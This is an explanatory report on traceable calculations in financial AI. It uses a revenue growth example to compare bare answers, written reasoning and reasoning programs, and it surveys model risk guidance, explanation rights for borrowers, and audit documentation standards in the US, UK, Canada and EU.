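# Traceable calculations in financial AI: what the rules require and how AI answers are evaluated

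## What a traceable calculation is and who relies on it

A traceable calculation is a figure that comes with a calculation trace, which is a record of its inputs, their sources and the operations that produced the result. Auditors, regulators and analysts wanted such records long before AI systems produced financial figures, but these systems can give a fluent answer without showing how they reached it. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, reports in its overview *GenAI* that the most common use of generative AI among its firms is summarizing documents and extracting information from them. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that go further and compute ratios and growth rates from company reports for use in investment and reporting decisions.

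### One figure in three forms

Suppose a company's revenue rises from $1,250 million one year to $1,400 million the next. A user asks an AI system how fast revenue grew, and the system answers "12%". This is correct, because growth is the change divided by the earlier figure, and 150 divided by 1,250 is 0.12. The system could have presented this answer in several ways. It could also have made the common mistake of dividing by the later figure.

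| Form | Correct calculation | Wrong denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 12% | 10.7% |
| Written reasoning | Revenue rose by 150, from 1,250 to 1,400. Dividing 150 by 1,250 gives 12%. | Revenue rose by 150, from 1,250 to 1,400. Dividing 150 by 1,400 gives 10.7%. |
| Reasoning program | subtract(1400, 1250), divide(#0, 1250) | subtract(1400, 1250), divide(#0, 1400) |

A bare answer is the figure alone. Written reasoning, which researchers often call chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model produces before or with its answer. A reasoning program is the same steps written as operations that a computer can execute. Numbering starts at zero, so #0 stands for the result of the first operation, here 150. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) used this notation in *FINQA*, a dataset of questions about company reports. They permitted ten operations, which they chose after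 consulting financial experts.

A growth rate of 10.7% is believable, so the answer alone doesn't reveal the mistake. The figure also correctly gives the increase as a share of this year's revenue. A reader with only the answer must find both revenue figures and redo the calculation, and even then can only guess why the results differ. The trace shows that the calculation divided the increase by this year's revenue of 1,400 instead of last year's 1,250.

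There are many chances to make this sort of mistake, because so much financial analysis consists of ratios, and every ratio needs a denominator. Division accounts for about 45% of the operations in the programs that Chen and colleagues collected. In a real case from Guan and colleagues, an AI system had to say how significant one segment of Caterpillar, the machinery maker, was to the company. It divided the segment's revenue by total company revenue and got 19.1%. The expected calculation used the combined revenue of the reportable segments and gave 17.5%. The system had retrieved both denominators. Its choice might well be defensible, but readers can't argue about it unless they can see which denominator the system used.

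A person has to read and follow written reasoning, and the text may not be what researchers call faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what actually produced the answer. A computer can run a reasoning program and confirm that it yields the stated figure, but this doesn't show that the calculation is right, since the program that divides by 1,400 also runs without error. Guan and colleagues make the same point about a calculation that takes revenue from the wrong reporting period. Running it again reproduces the answer but doesn't show whether the inputs and the formula suit the question.

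Neither trace in the table is complete, because neither records where 1,250 and 1,400 came from. A number's provenance includes the document it came from, its place in that document, and any calculation applied to it. *Mint-Agent* (2026), a paper on AI models built for finance, states that a trustworthy system must be able to recover the evidence it relied on and show the steps that connect facts to claims.

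### The systems that produce the figures

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and a random draw picks one of the likely ones. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), notes that the output may therefore vary even when the input stays the same. A model generates an answer such as "12%" in the same way as any other text. Unless the surrounding software passes the arithmetic to a calculator, there may be no separate calculation to inspect.

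An AI agent is a system that carries out a task for a user by planning and taking steps that nobody fixed in advance. Most of the agents discussed here are built around a language model. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into four stages, called retrieve, extract, calculate and synthesize. For the revenue question, such an agent would search for the company's reports, copy out 1,250 and 1,400, choose a formula and write a sentence with the result. In the *NumTrace* set-up, ordinary software evaluates the formula, and each stage logs its output so that a checker can find the earliest stage that went wrong. Many errors happen before any arithmetic, when the agent picks up the wrong number. FINRA lists the difficulty of tracing complicated, multi-step agent work among the risks that firms should consider.

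### Filings and their tags

The inputs often come from company filings, the reports that public companies must submit to a securities regulator. In the United States, most public companies file an annual report, Form 10-K, and a shorter Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters. Anyone can read both on EDGAR, the online database of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, from the SEC's investor-education office, a 10-K contains the income statement, balance sheet, cash flow statement and explanatory notes, along with a description of the business, its risks and management's account of the results.

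The checks on a revenue figure in a 10-K do not cover a growth rate that an AI system later computes from it. The company prepares the figure, its chief executive and chief financial officer certify the report's accuracy, and an independent accountant audits the annual statements. The law also requires the SEC to review each public company's financial statements at least once every three years, though the SEC does not vouch for the numbers.

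A filing can also contain several numbers that sound like the one a reader wants. Revenue may appear for the whole company, for each segment and for each quarter, and companies may publish measures that depart from standard accounting rules if they show how these differ from the nearest standard figure. XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) is a tagging standard that helps tell such numbers apart by attaching a meaning to each one in a form that software can read. XBRL International's *XBRL Essentials* breaks down a 2013 profit of $10 million at "Acme Inc." into a value (10 million), a concept (profit), an entity (Acme Inc.), a period (2013) and a unit (dollars).

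An SEC report (2026) traces the US requirement to 2009 rules that require companies to file their financial statements in XBRL, a tagged data format. Amendments in 2018 phased in Inline XBRL, which puts the tags inside the document people read. The SEC's *Inline XBRL* explains that readers of such a filing can click on a number to see its definition and reporting period.

A number's binding is the entity, accounting concept, period, unit and scope it refers to. Scope is what the number covers, such as one firm or a whole group of affiliated firms. Zhu and colleagues added it because the other four fields do not always determine what a total includes. A number can have the right provenance but the wrong binding. Suppose the 1,250 in the example was last year's revenue for one division, while the 1,400 is this year's revenue for the whole company. An agent could copy both numbers exactly, cite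 the right pages and divide correctly, and the 12% would still be wrong. For each number, Zhu and colleagues therefore keep a record that includes its exact location in the filing, what the agent took it to mean, what the number printed there actually means, and the formula, if there was one.

Tags make that comparison much easier, but Zhu and colleagues note that a derived value need not have its own tag. The two revenue figures may therefore have tags even though the 12% has none. Companies may also add their own concepts to the standard list where their regulator allows it, which makes comparison between companies harder.

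### Who checks a figure, and why

How much of a trace someone needs depends on what they must do with the figure. *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), a report from CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, frames this as the question "explainable to whom?" and distinguishes six user groups with different needs.

An analyst who signs a research report is responsible for its contents. Under CFA Institute's *Standard V(A) Diligence and Reasonable Basis*, members must have "a reasonable and adequate basis" for any analysis or recommendation, supported by appropriate research. An analyst who prints "12%" because an AI system returned it can say very little if a client asks about the basis. The supporting records also matter apart from the result. In an example that CFA Institute attaches to its standard on keeping records, an analyst changes employers and takes copies of the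 documents behind a successful model. The documents belong to the old firm, so the analyst must recreate the supporting records at the new firm to keep using the model.

Analysts inside companies, who explain to management why costs or sales differed from the budget, are in a similar position. *Auditable by Construction* (2026) calls an explanation that nobody can trace to authoritative sources "unusable" in a finance department, because decisions with legal and audit consequences depend on it. The paper proposes a system to supply such traces, so it may overstate the need for them.

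A bank's model validator examines the quantitative models the bank relies on, independently of the people who built them. The validator checks whether a method is sound and performs well over many cases, so a single figure such as a growth rate would not normally reach this person. For US banks, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, defines a model as a complex quantitative method and excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets.

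An external auditor needs evidence to support an opinion on a company's financial statements. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, defines recalculation as "checking the mathematical accuracy of information" and reperformance as independently carrying out procedures that company staff originally performed. In the revenue example, recalculation would mean dividing 150 by 1,250 again, while reperformance would mean repeating the company's procedure, which might include going back to the source for the two revenue figures. An auditor who receives only "12%" can do neither without first finding out how it was calculated.

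A supervisor, such as a banking or securities regulator, wants to know whether the firm has its systems under control. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the AI models they use for critical activities, so that supervisors can judge whether the outputs are appropriate and hold the firm accountable. A supervisor probably cares less about one growth rate than about whether the firm could account for any such figure on request.

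The customer's loan, premium or claim depends on the figure, so the customer usually has the most at stake. Customers also usually have the least technical knowledge, so they need a reason in plain words, with enough detail to notice if the firm has used a wrong fact. A log of operations on dozens of variables would be of little use to them.

### Explaining a model and reconstructing a figure

People use "explain" for two different requests. A rejected borrower who asks why a bank's model gave them a credit score of 610 wants to know how a statistical model behaves. Someone who asks where a 12% figure in a research report comes from wants to see the inputs and the arithmetic.

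A modern credit model learns its parameters from data on past borrowers, and nobody wrote a rule that would let a person understand how it arrived at 610. Specialists therefore study the model's behavior after the fact, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe the main techniques. SHAP divides a prediction among the applicant's characteristics, attributing part of it to income, for example, and part to credit history. LIME makes many small changes to the applicant's data, observes how the output changes and fits a simpler model to the results. A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change that would have altered the decision, as in "your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". All of these techniques can misrepresent what the model did, and a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation. There is also no generally accepted test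 of whether an explanation is correct.

There is such a test for the 12%. A second person can repeat the calculation, which has two inputs and two operations, and see whether the result is 12%. Deciding whether the inputs were the right ones still takes judgment about company accounts, which people in finance know how to make.

Succeeding at one task does not guarantee success at the other. A bank that has stored the applicant's data and the model's parameters can usually run the model again and get exactly 610, but that does not tell the applicant why the result was 610. A language model may have billions of parameters, and no one may be able to say why it produced a particular growth rate, but anyone with the two revenue figures and the program can confirm that the rate follows from them.

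Sources define "explainability" and "interpretability" differently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it reached that output, and they acknowledge that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses the words the other way round. Both questions are about a model.

Many real decisions involve both requests. In one of CFA Institute's sample explanations, a loan would have been approved if the applicant's debt-to-income ratio had been 4% lower. The applicant might object that the model gives the ratio too much weight, and the bank would have to explain the model to respond. But the applicant might also suspect that the bank counted a debt that no longer exists. To check that, someone has to reconstruct how the bank calculated the ratio. SHAP can't show this, because it attributes part of the score to the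 ratio whether or not the bank calculated it correctly.

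## Rules on explaining financial models

Few financial rules require a firm to show the arithmetic behind a particular figure. Most concern whether a bank understands and has tested its model, and whether customers can learn why the bank turned them down. Guidance on models is largely advice from supervisors, but a lender's duties to rejected borrowers are law, and borrowers can sue over them.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

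For fifteen years the main American text was SR 11-7, guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. Model risk is the risk of loss from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. The guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Much of it was impossible to follow without some explanation of the model, although it did not use the word "explainability". Documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked and what its limits were. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, staff who used a model also had to be able to question its assumptions when its outputs made no sense.

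SR 11-7 was formally only guidance, but examiners could cite weak model practices in their findings, and large banks set up whole departments to follow it. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. This conclusion concerned procedure and created no new way to enforce SR 11-7 against a bank.

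The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The OCC and the FDIC issued the same text. The three agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to apply to smaller banks only where their models are unusually complex or widespread.

Section II of the guidance narrows the definition of a model. A model must now be a "complex" quantitative method, and the list of theories it may apply no longer includes mathematical ones. The agencies exclude simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". Conventional machine learning, such as a credit-scoring model trained on past loans, is still covered.

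How much work a bank should put into a covered model depends on the model's materiality, the agencies' term for how much the bank's decisions rely on the output and what the output is used for. If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it may need to do little more than list the model and watch for changes. A model that helps set the bank's capital would get far more scrutiny.

Validation has three components. Take a model that predicts which borrowers will default:

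- **Conceptual soundness.** The validator examines the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. Someone might ask, for instance, why a model for small-business loans learned only from loans made in good years.
- **Outcomes analysis.** The validator compares outputs with what later happened. If the model predicted that 2% of a group would default and 5% did, the bank may need to recalibrate it or build another.
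- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

An assessment of conceptual soundness traditionally includes the theory behind the model. In a concession to machine learning, the agencies now accept that for some models "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank could support an opaque model for predicting defaults partly by showing that its predictions stay close to those of a simpler model. This comparison provides evidence about the model's outputs but explains very little about how it produces them.

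These components suit predictions better than calculated figures. Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with a later event, but a growth rate has no such event because it is already right or wrong when someone computes it. The agencies also warn in the guidance that a sound model with accurate outputs can still pose a high risk if people misapply it, and this applies to calculated figures too. For example, a reader might take one division's correctly calculated growth rate for the growth of the whole company.

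The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore cannot criticize a bank merely for skipping a validation step, but can act if that failure puts the bank in danger.

### Where an AI-written ratio falls

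Suppose a credit analyst at a large bank asks an AI agent how fast a borrower's revenue grew, and the agent answers 12%. SR 26-2 excludes this figure both because the calculation, a subtraction and a division, is simple arithmetic and because the agent that chose and carried it out is generative AI.

The agencies say they left out generative AI because it is new, but they give no reason for leaving out arithmetic. They presumably did so because a sum in a spreadsheet is too simple to need a validator. Neither reason applies to the agent's choice of inputs and formula, which is the part of its work most likely to go wrong. That choice is not arithmetic, and a bank would have to control it even if the technology were old.

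The bank still has to control generative AI. The footnote that excludes it from the guidance also states that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The bank therefore decides nearly everything about those controls. One bank might require the agent to store its inputs and formula for every figure, while another might only ask the analyst to glance at the answer, and the footnote does not favor either approach.

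The 12% can also fall under the guidance as an input to another model. If the analyst enters it into the bank's default model, the guidance covers that model, and the agencies say testing may include a critical assessment of data quality and inputs. A validator who traced the number back would want to know where it came from. Similarly, if the agent runs one of the bank's existing statistical models, the guidance covers that model but not the agent.

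*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in the trade newspaper *American Banker*, objects to this arrangement. According to the piece, the guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, for themselves.

### What American examiners use for generative AI

When the agencies published SR 26-2, they also promised a public request for information on model risk management, with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. OCC (2026) wrote in its April bulletin that the agencies would issue it soon. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's note dated July 9, still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it since. ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021) reported an earlier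 request that is easy to confuse with this one. It dates from March 2021 and covered governance, risk management and controls for AI.

Bank examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reported that their umbrella group had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners to use.

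The OCC went furthest, introducing a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of November 4. The framework covers ordinary AI products as well as advanced ones, because the agency, following an executive order, now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. It is mainly for generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance already deals with other models (OCC, 2026). It therefore fills part of the gap.

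The framework has sixteen components, including data governance, testing, and documentation and auditability. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, with less weight given to technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By that reasoning, a growth rate would need little control in an analyst's rough notes and more in a loan decision.

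Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability and provenance among the factors that a bank could weigh when it classifies a use of AI by risk. Data governance may also cover lineage, meaning the path that data took through the bank's systems. All three would help a bank trace a calculation, but the summary presents them as optional. Morrison Foerster concludes that the framework sets no enforceable standards and creates no new expectations for banks. In practice, the framework will influence banks through the questions that examiners ask. A bank that cannot say where an agent's figure came from may have a difficult examination, even though it has broken no rule in the framework.

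### Britain and Canada

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published its model risk principles as Supervisory Statement SS1/23 in May 2023. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025. Both have a broader scope than SR 26-2.

| | SR 26-2 (US) | SS1/23 (UK) | E-23 (Canada) |
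|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks, building societies and large investment firms with approval to use their own models for capital | Federally regulated financial institutions, including banks and insurers |
| In effect from | April 2026 | May 2024 | May 2027 |
| Output that makes a method a model | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative or qualitative output | Any results from processed input data |
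| Generative AI | Excluded | Not excluded | Included, since the definition names AI and machine learning methods |
| Legal force | Guidance; a departure alone brings no criticism | Supervisory expectation | Supervisory expectation |

The PRA counts qualitative output in its definition of a model, which matters for AI agents. A language model applies statistical techniques to input data, and its output is often a paragraph of analysis with a few figures in it. An agent that writes such a paragraph therefore has a good chance of counting as a model under the British rules even if it doesn't under the American ones. The division used to calculate a growth rate in that paragraph would probably not count as a model under either. But the PRA also asks firms to consider applying the relevant parts of their model controls to calculations outside the definition if they are complex and have a material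 bearing on business decisions. A single growth rate is hardly complex, but a chain of fifty calculations that an agent performs to value a company might be.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the PRA treats a lack of explainability as adding to a model's complexity, which raises the model's risk rating and so the scrutiny it should get. The PRA also expects model users to understand a model's merits and limitations. OSFI's 2023 draft went further and expected validators to make sure that a model's stakeholders could understand it.

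The British and Canadian texts are not statutes, and a firm cannot be fined simply for departing from a paragraph of either. But neither supervisor has published anything like the American promise to withhold criticism. A bank that ignores the text should expect its supervisor to raise the matter, and serious failures can count as breaches of the underlying binding rules on governance and risk management.

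The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British firms treat their customers, has declined to write rules specific to AI and relies on rules that apply whatever technology a firm uses. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to communicate in a way that customers can understand. The Senior Managers regime makes named executives accountable for their part of the business. The FCA can enforce both, and its published work on good practice gives some indication of what it hopes to see. Neither the two sets of rules nor the published work specifies how much of a calculation a firm should keep or disclose.

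In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this approach, accusing the financial authorities of waiting to see what happened. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much senior managers should understand about the AI systems they are responsible for. The same month the FCA launched the Mills Review, led by its executive Sheldon Mills, into how AI could change retail financial services in the longer term. The review was due to report to the FCA's board in summer 2026, but its questions were about markets, consumers and the regulator's future role, so it was unlikely to produce a detailed standard for explaining a model or a figure.

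### Decisions about individual people

A person denied a loan or a phone contract because of an automated score has stronger rights than this guidance gives a supervisor. In the European Union, those rights come first from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

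The meaning of that phrase was unclear for years, until the EU Court of Justice ruled on it on February 27, 2025, in Case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-information company Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, but it refused to give details, citing trade secrets.

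The Court held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every processing step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, a form of counterfactual explanation. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority.

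The judgment gives some help to a customer who suspects an error in a calculation. The company must explain the procedure it actually applied, so a plausible account of how such scores usually work is not enough. Article 15 also entitles her to a copy of her personal data, which she can check for a debt she has already paid. But she does not receive a calculation trace. If the company had the right income and debts but divided one by the other wrongly, a short description of the procedure might not reveal the mistake. The Court put intelligibility ahead of completeness, which makes sense for a customer but would not give an auditor enough detail.

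The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. The provider must manage the system's risks, govern its training data, document it, and design it so that users can interpret its output and a human can oversee it. The system must also record events automatically. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) describes this logging duty as a prerequisite for traceability. A lender that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it and, before first use, must assess its effect on fundamental rights.

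Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by a decision made using a high-risk AI system a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so people affected by fully automated decisions still rely mainly on the GDPR. Article 86 matters more when a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a score. The Act is directly binding, and breaches of its duties for high-risk systems can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

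The Act as adopted applied these duties to credit scoring from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so the date that binds a lender depends on the amended text.

American law has required lenders to give reasons for rejecting applicants for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that rejects a completed application must normally give the applicant an adverse-action notice within 30 days. The notice must state the specific principal reasons for the decision or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, and the lender cannot just state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

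The notice can be very short, however. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It also allows a lender to name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an adequate reason. An applicant whose notice lists a high debt-to-income ratio does not learn what the ratio was, which debts it included or whether the lender calculated it correctly. The Fair Credit Reporting Act helps when the decision relied on a credit report. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report, which shows some of the inputs but not the lender's calculations, and dispute mistakes in it.

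The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau has since withdrawn dozens of guidance documents and taken a lighter approach to enforcement. The statute and the regulation require the notice regardless of any circular. The Bureau's November 2025 proposal to amend Regulation B dealt with other matters, mainly whether a lending policy's unequal effects can make it discriminatory. Applicants can still sue a lender that fails to give reasons.

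### Whether explanation rules keep better models out of use

A bank that tries to meet these requirements may end up with a worse model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe this problem in a 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports supervisors worldwide. The paper gives their own views and is not binding, but it is written for supervisors.

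Most of the reviewed model guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States don't mention explainability, but their requirements for documented logic, sound concepts and a board that understands the model imply it. A deep neural network can't meet a strict reading of these requirements, because nobody can conclusively attribute its output to particular combinations of inputs. Supervisors also want closer scrutiny of riskier models. An opaque model in an important use counts as risky, so it faces stronger demands for explanation even though it is harder to explain. Under the Emirati standards, a firm must treat a model from an outside supplier as unfit for purpose if it does not fully understand the model.

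The case against strict rules is that they can also harm people. If a complex model predicts default more accurately, a bank without it will lend to some people who cannot repay and refuse others who could. Capital rules require a bank's credit estimates to be "plausible and intuitive", but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an example from the Dutch authorities in which AI sometimes produces an estimate that looks odd but turns out to be better than the traditional one. A validator who rejects every odd result would reject these better estimates too.

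Banks have made this argument for years. After the 2021 request for information, *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models* reported worries that new rules would stifle promising methods. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) later asked the US government for an approach to model risk that was "risk-based and innovation-centric". Both complaints come from interested parties, and neither includes a measurement of how much the rules have reduced accuracy. But some officials share the concern. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wanted a lighter touch for low-risk uses of AI. According to Central Banking's *Ex-OCC chief urges new approach to AI explainability*, Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, wants banks and regulators to explain language models with a focus on decisions instead of academic analysis.

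Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a compromise. A developer who wants a complex model would first have to justify it against simpler ones, by showing how much better it performs across quite different scenarios. If the model then falls somewhat short of the explainability standard, the supervisor could waive the shortfall, provided that its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" and the use is not too risky. In return the bank would accept other safeguards:

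- frequent tests, some by third parties, of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results;
- continuous monitoring of its outputs;
- stronger data governance and human oversight;
- circuit breakers, which stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions.

Models that set a bank's capital requirement are a greater concern, because the bank gains when its model estimates less risk. For these models, the paper suggests that supervisors could allow complex models only for some types of exposure, or could apply a stricter output floor. An output floor limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its requirement below the standard method. Under the Basel III agreement the floor is 72.5%, so if the standard method gives risk-weighted assets of $100 billion, the bank must count at least $72.5 billion, even if its own models produce a lower figure. A higher floor, such as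 85%, would reduce both the damage an error in an opaque model could do and the bank's gain from using that model.

The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may be smaller than it looks. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, doubt that complex models always predict better than interpretable ones. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further in 2019, arguing that when the data consist of well-defined variables such as income and payment history, a carefully built simple model often does about as well as a complex one. Credit data are mostly of this kind. The proposed comparison with simpler models is a good way to settle the question case by case, though a bank that has already paid for a complex model has little reason to work hard on the simple one.

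Another reply is that good performance figures can hide errors that an explanation would expose. The international body of insurance supervisors, whose work the paper cites, warns that an insurer with an opaque model may underprice some risks without noticing. The model can look accurate on past claims and still be wrong about a new kind of policy. For generative AI, performance itself may be hard to establish. Singapore's monetary authority found that banks have no known right answer to test against in some newer uses of the technology. In those cases, banks could not show the clearly superior performance that a waiver would depend on.

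The safeguards have a similar limit. A model that always divides by the wrong year's revenue would pass every repeatability test, and a human reviewer can catch the mistake only if they can see what the model divided by.

A default model may predict better because it combines hundreds of variables in ways that no one can follow, so requiring a bank to use a simpler model could make its predictions less accurate. The bank does not face this trade-off with a ratio such as a growth rate, because making the calculation harder to follow does not make it more accurate. An agent can use an opaque language model to find the two revenue figures and still record both figures, their sources and the division. Keeping this record takes some storage and engineering work, but the bank can still use the better model.

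## Rules on records, audit evidence and the reconstruction of figures

The record-keeping duties of auditors, banks and securities firms apply whether a person, a spreadsheet or an agent produced a figure. These duties come closer to requiring a calculation trace than the rules on models do. Auditors have binding standards on what their files must contain, while banks have supervisory principles about data. Securities firms also have binding rules, but regulators have not settled how these apply to AI.

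### What an audit file must show

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of US public companies and inspects the firms that carry them out. Its *AS 1215* covers audit documentation, the written record that supports an auditor's conclusions. The file must contain enough information for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what the audit team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. It must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and the date of each. The standard assumes that this auditor has studied the company's industry, but the file must make sense without explanation from the team. The PCAOB drew on a similar test in the federal standard for government audits.

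Suppose an audit team's agent calculates that a company's revenue grew by 12%, and the team uses this figure to judge whether reported sales are plausible. A note in the file reading "revenue growth 12%, reasonable" gives the conclusion but not the evidence or the procedure. The note would fail the test because an outsider could not tell which revenue figures the agent used.

The team could not easily fix the gap later. Under AS 1215, auditors who find after closing the file that they may have skipped a procedure need persuasive evidence that they did the work, and an oral explanation alone is not enough. The standard does not mention AI, but an agent's explanation months later of how it reached 12% would probably be no better, because the agent would generate a new account that might not match what it originally did.

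Auditors should also identify the items they inspected. For a sample of payments, they might list the check numbers. For a systematic sample, they can record the selection rule, such as every 40th invoice from October to December, starting with number 452. Either record lets another person pull the same documents.

The file must also include information that contradicts the team's final conclusion on a significant matter. If the agent returned 12% on one run and 10.7% on another, and the difference was relevant to such a matter, the team could not simply delete the second result. A minor ratio needs less documentation, because the amount required depends partly on the risk of error, the judgment involved and the importance of the evidence.

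Auditors must keep the file for seven years after they release their report. They should assemble the final version within 14 days of the release, and after that they may add to it but not delete anything. Each addition needs a date, a name and a reason. The 14-day limit applied first to firms that audited more than 100 public companies, for fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2024, and a year later to other firms. Further amendments to AS 1215 take effect on December 15, 2026, together with QC 1000, a new standard on audit firms' quality control. Prickett (2026), in *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*, reported that last-minute changes to QC 1000 left that date in place. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* already included the experienced-auditor test before these amendments.

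### Recalculation, re-performance and electronic evidence

If a company's agent calculated a growth rate with the wrong denominator, recalculation would still confirm the result, but re-performance from the filings would probably expose the mistake.

Under AS 1105, the PCAOB's evidence standard, auditors cannot make up for poor-quality evidence by collecting more of the same type. A hundred successful recalculations by the same program therefore support its choice of inputs no more than one does. The standard also generally treats evidence that auditors obtain directly as more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly, so an auditor who opens the 10-K has better evidence than one who reads the agent's quotation from it.

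Companies often give auditors schedules and reports that staff or software prepared. An auditor who uses these as evidence should test whether they are accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over their accuracy and completeness. If a company's AI agent produces thousands of ratios, the auditor might test the company's controls over the agent instead of tracing every ratio. The auditor would then need evidence that the controls worked, and stored calculation traces would be a good source.

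In June 2024, the PCAOB amended AS 1105 and AS 2301 to address technology-assisted analysis, the use of software to analyze electronic information in an audit. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Adopts New Rules for Auditors on Technology-Aided Analysis* gives examples such as comparing a company's data with a third party's and recalculating company information. The PCAOB wanted to reduce the risk that auditors using such tools will sign a report without enough evidence. The amendments apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. For a company with a calendar fiscal year, the first affected audit is the 2026 audit, normally finished in early 2027.

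One new paragraph, .10A, covers electronic information that a company received from outside and passed to its auditor, such as a data file from its bank. The auditor should find out where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor should then test whether the company changed it, or test the controls over that process. PCAOB's *Release No. 2025-004* (2025) added guidance on applying the paragraph. The Center for Audit Quality (2025) explained that the board will not penalize an auditor for omitting the separate test if there is no more than a remote possibility that a change made the information unreliable.

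The amendments do not specifically address AI, as CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1* points out. American auditors must therefore work out what the general standards require of an agent's calculation. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reported that Christina Ho, then a PCAOB member, wanted the board to give firms clear principles on model validation and documentation.

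### International standards and British guidance

Many other countries base their audits on the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes. ISA 230, on documentation, has a very similar experienced-auditor test, and ISA 500 covers audit evidence. The board has proposed revising ISA 500 and two related standards, partly because technology has changed. The board's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* invites comments until December 15, 2026, and its *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) targets late 2027 for the final text.

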